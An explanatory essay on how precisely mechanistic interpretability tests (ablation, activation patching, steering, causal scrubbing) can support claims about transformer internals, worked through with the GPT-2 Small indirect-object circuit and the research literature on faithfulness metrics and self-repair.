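# How precise can claims about neural network mechanisms be, given the tests available?

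## What do researchers claim about a network's internals, and how do they test it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation. Its constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer, so anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it without knowing what the numbers are for. Researchers try to work out what the parts do, and report, for example, that one part of a language model detects repeated words, or that a pattern of activity represents refusing a request.

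*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrowest technical use, a researcher has to identify the intermediate causal steps inside the network that turn input into output. Observing the network's activity is not enough, because the activity of some part can rise and fall with a concept without influencing the output. Researchers therefore change the activity and see whether the output changes.

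Developers already use readings of a model's internal activity when they vet it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of such readings in its pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing need at the company to investigate why models misbehave. Precision matters in this work because an auditor who finds one mechanism behind a model's deception, and wrongly concludes that it is the only one, may approve a model that still deceives.

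### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates the vector in a series of layers.

Most researchers now think about this process in the way that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at each token is a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the total, computes something, and adds its result back in:

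new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the network converts the total into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the parts contribute by addition, a researcher can ask how much of a final score came from each of them. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation makes the sum less tidy than that, but the approximation is usually good enough to work with.)

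The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, collects information from the tokens with large weights, and adds it to the stream at the current token. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends and what it then copies are separable questions, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

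The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is made up of neurons and processes each token position separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. For this reason, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on. Layers, heads and neurons are all components, meaning parts of the network on which a researcher can intervene.

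Some claims concern directions and features, which are not specified in the network's architecture. A vector is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Researchers often take the position along such a line to represent a concept. They turned to directions because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a unit of meaning that researchers attribute to the network, usually a direction found with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity by combining a few directions from a large dictionary.

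Researchers still dispute whether neurons should have been replaced as the unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The two results are compatible, because each neuron could be fairly easy to interpret even if there are too many to go through.

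A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. They draw it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs, neurons or features, and whose edges are the paths from one node's output to another node.

### From coarse claims to fine ones

The grain of a claim is how much detail it gives about which unit is involved, what role it plays, on which inputs, and how large its effect is. "Layer 9 matters for this task" is coarse because it places something useful in the layer but specifies nothing else. "This head matters" narrows the location but still doesn't specify a role.

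Saying that a head does a particular job is a stronger claim than saying that the head matters. A researcher who calls a head a name copier predicts what it will do with names nobody has tried yet, and rules out other jobs that would make the head matter just as much. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why such claims are useful. A model that refuses a request might be relying on a concept of toxicity, or on a crude cue such as the mention of a demographic group. The first kind of model is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests. Knowing only that layer 9 matters doesn't show which kind a model is, because that is true of both.

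The claim "this direction encodes concept C" attaches a meaning to a line in activation space. In a well-known case, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards or away from refusing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that such a direction need not be the only form in which the model represents refusal. The word "encodes" is vague about this, because it can mean either that the direction holds some information about the concept or that it is the place where the model keeps it. The most ambitious claim is "these parts and connections run algorithm A", which specifies what every node does and what information every edge carries.

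A claim about a network's internals can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in another, so these claims can't all be ranked on a single scale. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron adds the token "John" for both a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what activates it does not mention John. Even for a unit as small as a single neuron, how one describes its role depends on whether one looks at what activates it or what it adds.

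### Three tests and a common measure

All the tests in this field have the same skeleton. A researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with some internal activity altered, and compares a chosen measure of the output. With h for the activity of a component and m for the measure, the form that Mueller and colleagues take from the statistics of cause and effect comes to this:

effect = m(normal run) − m(run with h altered)

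The tests differ in what replaces h.

**Ablation** replaces it with a reference value r that should carry no relevant information, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs:

h ← r

**Activation patching** replaces the activity on one input, x, with the activity of the same component on another input, x′:

h(x) ← h(x′)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activity with the saved version. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. Here, that difference is the landmark. If the Louvre prompt were replaced with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the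 difference would be the language, and the test might not detect the components that recall where the Colosseum is.

**Steering** keeps the activity and adds a chosen vector v to it, with a number α that sets the strength:

h ← h + αv

The vector might be a refusal direction, and the researcher would then check whether the model declines harmless requests.

Researchers also have to choose the measure m carefully. For tasks with one right answer and an obvious wrong one, a common choice is the logit difference, the right answer's logit, or score, minus the wrong answer's. Suppose that for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12. The logit difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". If ablating a head lowers the logit for "Mary" to 13 and leaves "John" at 12, the logit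 difference falls to 1, so the effect of the ablation is 2.

Subtracting one logit from the other removes many irrelevant effects. For example, a component that raises the logits of all names equally, because the sentence needs a name at that point, does not change the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because it fits the network's additive structure. In their example, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference alone does not show whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" fell, so they advise checking the two separately.

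### An early worked example: who gets the drink?

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 Small completes it. The study is still a reference case in the field. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which is tiny next to any current model, but researchers still use it as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same model and task to study the prompts that the model gets wrong.

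In indirect object identification, the task is to predict the person who receives the object, not the one who gives it. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, with names from a list of 100. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". That may partly explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of just under 80%.

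A simple procedure solves the task. Find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sorted the heads into seven classes. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
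| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
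| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do the copying if a researcher knocks out the name movers |

The name movers show how researchers get from claiming that a head matters to claiming what it does. Wang and colleagues began with a narrow form of patching that they named path patching. For each head in turn, they replaced its activity with its activity on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the output only by routes that pass through no other head. The logit difference dropped sharply when they changed any of three heads in the late layers. At this point, the evidence supported the claim that these heads matter and act directly on the output.

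The researchers inferred the heads' job from other evidence. The heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, which suggested that they attend to a name and copy it. Over 500 samples, a head's attention to a name correlated above 0.81 with how much the head raised that name's score. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the top five tokens. The rate was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

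Only the first step, path patching, intervenes on the running network. The attention weights and the correlation are observations, and the copying score is calculated from the head's own weights. Together, these steps make a good case for the label "name mover" on sentences of this type, but path patching alone would not have settled whether the label fits.

The team also tested what information the S-inhibition heads send by patching in activity from sentences where the repeated name, its position, or both had changed. The position mattered more than twice as much as the name. Other labels have less evidence behind them. Three of the 26 heads have attention patterns so blurred that the paper calls them "fuzzy" members of their class. The paper also lists several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that the team skipped for lack of time.

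Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the activity of all heads outside it with averages and found that 87% of the logit difference survived. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full network's behaviour that it reproduces when the rest is ablated. High faithfulness does not rule out that another set of heads would do as well. The circuit's heads also did not produce this result alone, because the MLPs kept running throughout the test. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, and the model preferred "John".

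## When is a claim finer than the test behind it?

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference after they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Whether that result supports a claim like "these 26 heads do the task" depends on what else could have produced the same number. To judge that, we need to know exactly how the test was run and what the claim implies.

### The parts of a test

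A test consists of an intervention (which activity the researcher changes, and to what), a set of inputs, a metric, and a tolerance. The tolerance is how far apart two results must be before the researcher treats them as different.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the first three parts as one formula. A reported score is an average over inputs X and interventions I:

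score = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here Y is the metric, scaled from 0 to 1, D is the population of inputs, and Π is the population of interventions. Changing D or Π changes what the score measures. In one of Asiaee's examples, a researcher tests a simplified model against the full network by replacing internal values in both at the same time with values from another input, then comparing the outputs. The test is mild if each value has a 10% chance of being replaced and severe if the chance is 50%. A simplified model could pass at 10% and fail at 50%, so the claim that it is "faithful" is incomplete without the percentage.

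The choice of metric can hide whole parts of a mechanism. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The original work used a difference between output scores as its metric. Its circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no other part of the circuit fed into that feature. When Mueller used the same method with the feature's activation as the metric, the resulting circuit contained a chain leading up to the feature: detectors for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

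A test's resolution is the smallest difference between rival explanations that its results can reveal. The original metric's resolution was too low to distinguish between explanations of how the network builds the layer 3 feature.

### Four axes

Grain and resolution both vary along four axes. The table's examples are about the name movers from the previous example, the heads that copy the remaining name to the output.

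| Axis | Coarser claim | Finer claim | What the finer claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Something in this layer matters | This head matters | Interventions on single heads |
| Role | This head matters | This head copies names | A result that would come out differently if the head did another job |
| Range of inputs | It does so in sentences from these templates | It does so whenever a sentence has a giver and a receiver | Sentences from outside the templates |
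| Size of effect | It raises the score of the right name | It accounts for two thirds of the logit difference | A tolerance small enough to tell two thirds from, say, a half |

On the first axis, Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often don't define their basic units. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do define theirs in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse to capture everything relevant. Ablating a whole layer could not show which of its heads was responsible for an effect, however many prompts they ran.

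Role is usually the hardest axis to test, because ablating components with different jobs can cause the same drop in performance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to state the operation they think the component performs, then derive which downstream quantities should change and which should stay roughly the same. Matching the network's outputs isn't enough, because an explanation can reproduce every output while using different steps from the network's (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

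Precision in one respect doesn't make up for imprecision in another. A researcher who ablates a single neuron on a million prompts will know its average effect very precisely, but may still not know what the neuron does.

### When a claim is too fine

A claim is too fine when it excludes rivals that predict the same results on every test that the researcher has run. More exactly, an explanation E fits the evidence if, for every test t,

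|result that E predicts on t − result observed on t| ≤ tolerance of t

The explanations that fit the test results make up the equivalence class. A claim is finer than the tests behind it if it rules out any of these explanations; otherwise, the evidence supports it. When a claim is too fine, the researcher can either run a new test for which these explanations predict different results or make the claim coarser.

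Take an input on which two neurons, a and b, are both active and the network gives the right answer. Here are three explanations of how the answer depends on them, with what each predicts if a researcher removes one neuron:

| Explanation | Answer after removing a | Answer after removing b |
|---|---|---|
| Only a matters | Wrong | Right |
| Either neuron suffices | Right | Right |
| The network needs both | Wrong | Wrong |

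Suppose the researcher removes a and the answer becomes wrong. This rules out "either neuron suffices" but does not distinguish between the other two explanations. Both imply that the network needs a on this input, so the evidence supports that claim, but not the claim that a alone is responsible. A separate run with only b removed would show which explanation is correct, since no two rows of the table are the same.

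More of the same evidence would not distinguish the two explanations. They would make the same prediction even if the researcher removed *a* on a thousand similar inputs or measured the output to ten decimal places.

The result also depends on which explanations the researcher has considered. A fourth explanation is that neither neuron matters and some other part of the network produces the answer. In that case, the network would still answer correctly with a or b removed alone, just as it would if either neuron sufficed. The researcher has to remove a and b together to distinguish these two explanations.

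Mueller uses the term overdetermination for cases in which two causes are each sufficient for an effect. Most causal tests in interpretability rely on David Hume's idea, later made precise by the philosopher David Lewis, that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without that cause. In an overdetermined case, the effect still happens when only one of the causes is removed, so someone who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither is a cause.

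Neuroscientists have used the same design on brains. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of a motor region show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Together, these results suggested that the two sides are partly redundant, and that either can keep the activity going and restore it in the other.

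### How many tests are feasible?

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets that a researcher could remove. Two neurons have only four, so a researcher can easily test them all. Twelve neurons have 4,096, and testing all of them on a thousand prompts takes about 4 million runs, which is feasible for a small model.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets of heads. Testing every subset on a single prompt would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion runs per second. A researcher can ablate all 144 heads individually, all 10,296 pairs, and perhaps all 487,344 groups of three. But if four heads could each do a job alone, the behaviour would survive every one of those ablations.

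Some ties are therefore easy to break, but others are out of reach of any exhaustive search. To find a group of four interchangeable heads, a researcher needs some reason to suspect those four. The figure of 2 × 10⁴³ also understates the number of possible tests, because it counts only removing heads with one fixed replacement value and leaves out patching, steering, and interventions on neurons or directions.

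### The framework of Joshi and colleagues

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. They ask researchers to specify three things:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly.
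- The intervention class is the set of manipulations that one would need in order to estimate it.
- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart.

In the two-neuron example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network needs b. The estimand is how much the network's answer changes when b is removed. If the researcher has removed only a, the equivalence class contains both "only a matters" and "the network needs both". These explanations imply different values for the estimand, so the evidence does not identify it.

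Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone who looks at them, weighs them and picks them up will find no difference, but testing them with a magnet will show one. An equivalence class therefore always depends on which interactions people have tried, and a new kind of test can split a class that years of older tests did not.

The framework also uses a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues work through the rungs with the example of refusal. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse.)

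| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusing? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will also work against new jailbreaks |
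| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

In this framework, a claim can go beyond its evidence in two ways. The claim can be on a higher rung than the evidence, as when a researcher shows that they can predict refusal from a layer and concludes that the layer produces it. Or both can be on the same rung, but the evidence fits more than one answer. For example, the evidence fits "only a matters" and "the network needs both" equally well, and someone who checked only the rungs would miss this. Joshi and colleagues annotated claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

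### Can a test settle what happened on one input?

One part of this framework is open to question. Joshi and colleagues say that ablation and patching provide evidence about averages over a set of prompts:

average effect = E[m(x with S altered)] − E[m(x)]

Here S is a set of components and m is the metric. To say that S was necessary for the output on one particular prompt, x₀, is to make a claim about a different quantity:

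effect on x₀ = m(x₀ with S altered) − m(x₀)

They place this claim on the third rung, and they regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

A paper that reports only the average effect of an ablation has not supported a claim about any single prompt. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 1 on average over 100 prompts, it may lower it by 1 on every prompt, or by 4 on 25 prompts and not at all on the other 75. An average of zero can result from large effects in opposite directions.

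A researcher can run a network on the same prompt twice, once normally and once with the intervention, and observe both outcomes under the same conditions. Counterfactuals are much harder in medicine because a patient who took a drug can't go back and not take it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as deterministic functions on which experiments are perfectly reproducible. McGrath and colleagues define the effect of an ablation for a single prompt, and they calculated layer effects for each of 1,209 prompts. Anyone who can report the average of these effects has already measured the effect on every prompt in the set.

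Joshi and colleagues defend their position with an example. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". What would it have output if the activity in layer 5 had been what it is for "The Colosseum is in"? Following Pearl, they answer such a question in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors that explain this particular run.
2. Set layer 5 to the Colosseum value.
3. Work out the result while holding the background factors fixed.

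They say that patching carries out only the second step, because the other two require a model of how hidden factors interact.

For a deterministic transformer, this seems wrong. As Asiaee notes, once the input and the intervention are fixed, there is no randomness left inside the network. The only background factor is the prompt, which the researcher already has, so the first step takes no inference. The third step consists of running the remaining layers. The required causal model is the network itself, and McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know it with certainty down to the individual parameters. Patching layer 5 on this prompt and reading the output therefore answers the counterfactual question. (Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.)

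The question "Would the output have changed without this layer?" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies what replaces the layer's activity, such as zeros or an average, and whether later components respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the total effect, where later components respond, from the direct effect, where they keep their original values. The two can differ on the same prompt. Once the researcher has made both choices, the answer can be calculated.

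The objection does hold for text that a model produces by random sampling. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, study what a given piece of text would have looked like if the model had been altered before writing it. They represent sampling as adding random noise to each logit and choosing the largest total:

next token = the token w with the largest value of (logit of w + noise for w)

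If Gumbel noise is added to each token's logit and the token with the highest total is chosen, every token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Once the noise is fixed, the text is fully determined, so a researcher who saved the random numbers can rerun the model with them and see what changes. If only the text was saved, the researcher must infer what the noise might have been, and the answer depends on an assumption about how the sampling worked. Two sampling methods can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still differ on what this particular text would have become. Counterfactual claims, the third rung, are therefore harder to establish for a saved conversation than for a logit difference.

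Precision is also harder to reach for claims about concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which activations to change, or to what values. To test the claim, researchers have to translate "recognised as harmful" into numbers, and different translations may give different results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the low-level details of such models as known but opaque. Rerunning the model shows exactly how the numbers change, but not which of them amount to recognising harm.

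Reaching the third rung doesn't break the tie between the two neurons either. That example was already about a single input, and removing *a* showed what would have happened on that input without *a*, but not whether *b* was also needed.

### Causal scrubbing

In the tests so far, the researcher makes a claim and then has to think of an experiment that could refute it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an early attempt to derive the experiment from the claim. A hypothesis has to imply which activations researchers can swap between inputs without harming the network's performance. An algorithm then makes as many of those swaps as it can, all at once, and measures how much of the performance remains.

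The researcher draws two graphs, one of the network's computation and one of the proposed explanation, and states which parts correspond. Suppose the explanation is that part A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D checks whether either is greater than 3, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, A's activity on one input should work just as well on the other. C's activity should be replaceable with its activity on any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted replacement at each point.

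A more specific hypothesis usually permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood Research tested several hypotheses about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored each one on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. In every hypothesis, three heads pass the important information to the output. The score was 88% when they added an account of where two of those heads get their information, and 84% when they added one for the third head instead. With both accounts, the score fell to 72%, and they concluded that the full explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

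Another test examined the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what came after it last time. In a two-layer model, a simple version of the account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised version recovered 86%, largely because it allowed information to travel along additional pathways. Protecting more pathways from swaps makes a high score easier to get. A hypothesis that permits no swaps at all would score 100% and explain nothing, so a score is informative only if we also know how fine-grained the hypothesis is.

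Causal scrubbing cannot reject some false hypotheses. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, a hypothesis based on the wrong one permits the same swaps as a hypothesis based on the right one, so both get the same score. The method also can't test a swap if no other input in the dataset has the required property.

An incomplete hypothesis can even score better because of what it leaves out. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to, which hurts performance on sentences where that name is correct. If a hypothesis leaves out these heads, the test scrambles their activity and removes some of that harm. The improvement can make up for the effect of scrambling other components the hypothesis has missed, so the hypothesis looks complete when it isn't.

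The method also lacks a clear tolerance. It allows a swap only if the hypothesis treats the two inputs as exactly equivalent, but Redwood Research were willing to accept hypotheses that recovered only part of the performance, which they called an inconsistency in their approach. Members of the team also raised doubts. According to a comment from a few months later, the scores were harder to interpret than expected, and Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote in a review of the work that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that explanations of toy modular-arithmetic models had held up well under the method.

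*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned three requirements for a circuit into formal statistical hypothesis tests and applied them to six published circuits. The requirements are that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit has no superfluous parts.

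## What can ablation confirm?

When researchers ablate a component, they replace its output with another vector, because the later layers still require an input. The choice of vector partly determines what the result means.

### Four replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the view that an ablation should measure how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. Ablating the component deletes whatever it had computed about the input, and only the harm from this deletion is relevant to that measurement. The ablation may also hurt the model by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If the replacement value resembles the component's output for some other sentence, later layers may process the prompt as if it were that sentence. If it conflicts with everything else in the residual stream, they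 may produce nonsense.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question the researcher is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the component added nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a reference set | What if it added the same typical output every time? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | What if its output belonged to a different input? |
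| Optimal | The constant that costs the model least | How well can the model do if this output can't depend on the input? |

Zero may be far from any value a component actually outputs. Suppose a head always adds between 9 and 11 along some direction, averaging 10, with the exact amount depending on the input. The later layers learned their weights with roughly 10 always present. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, and the resulting damage may have little to do with what the head computes about the input.

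For the same reason, mean and resample ablation can miss a contribution that is the same on every input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the sentences about Mary and John as an example. The next word in every sentence should be a name, so if a component signals this, its average output still carries the signal. Miller et al. advise zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include that component, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model chooses between the two names.

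A resampled value is one that the component produces on some input, whereas an average can be a value that it never takes. But resampling is noisy. When McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts, the effect varied substantially from one to the next. Resampling can also test a circuit more strictly than mean ablation does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports early experiments in which a resampling test taken from causal scrubbing was much harder to pass.

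For optimal ablation, the researcher searches for the best constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement A produces an average of the losses from the constants it might equal, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member:

loss with random A = average of loss(a) over the possible values a ≥ smallest loss(a)

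Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 Small with the Mary-and-John task. For the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. They attribute the difference to spoofing, since the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than zeros do. But some of the difference may reflect a component's real contribution, because an optimal constant can preserve a signal that the component normally supplies, such as "a name is due".

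### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for their circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues changed this method one step at a time. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of heads. It fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full network did. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

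A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing by the full network's result. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90% recovered, while dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in the real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

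They also examined a case with a known answer, a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit, whereas it does count under zero ablation, which destroys the information. An earlier study had run three circuit-finding algorithms with resampling, graded them against the zero-ablation answer, and concluded that they made mistakes. All three were perfect when graded against the resampling answer.

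Later work suggests that changing the replacement value often leaves a coarse conclusion intact but may change the size of the effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablations of the neurons that mattered most for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Replacing their activations with values from counterfactual inputs lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points, while replacing them with means lowered it by 6.2 points. Both methods barely affected other kinds of task, so both indicated that the neurons were specialised, despite the threefold difference in effect. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeros and means gave similar results. Ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the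 variation between samples.

Keeping only a set of heads and removing that set can also give conflicting evidence about its importance. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one selection of heads in a Llama model preserved the most accuracy on several languages when the researchers zeroed all other heads. Yet removing that selection did much less harm than removing a rival one. The paper suggests two explanations: other heads could do the same work, or zeroing them had removed some interference. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) avoids zeros because a bad result could mean either that a connection mattered or that the network had never received such an input.

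### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive an altered residual stream, so their outputs change. Sometimes these changes make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. In the classic case, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small copy the name more strongly once the name movers are ablated.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in their 7-billion-parameter model, using factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the logit of the model's original answer more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop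 in the answer's logit. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the source of backup heads. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

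self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average and very erratic from token to token, and ablation sometimes raised the logit.

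Some of the compensation for a removed head has mundane causes. Before the network computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, which lowers the divisor and makes the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token they selected, while resampling reduced it on about 91% of them. *GIM* (2025) identifies a similar problem inside attention. A head's attention weights at a token have to sum to one, so suppressing one source moves weight to the others.

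Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads that contribution and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

A null result from ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The component may do nothing, another may have compensated for its removal, or a later one may have been cancelling most of its output. The measured effect is small in all three cases. It supports only the claim that the network can do without the component on the inputs tested, when its output is replaced in that particular way.

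Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about self-repair when the goal is to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually partial, so the important ones still tend to stand out. They expect more mistakes about borderline components and on narrow tasks where self-repair is complete.

### Removing parts jointly

One way to tell a backup component from one that plays no role is to remove the main component first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with the circuit for Mary and John in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

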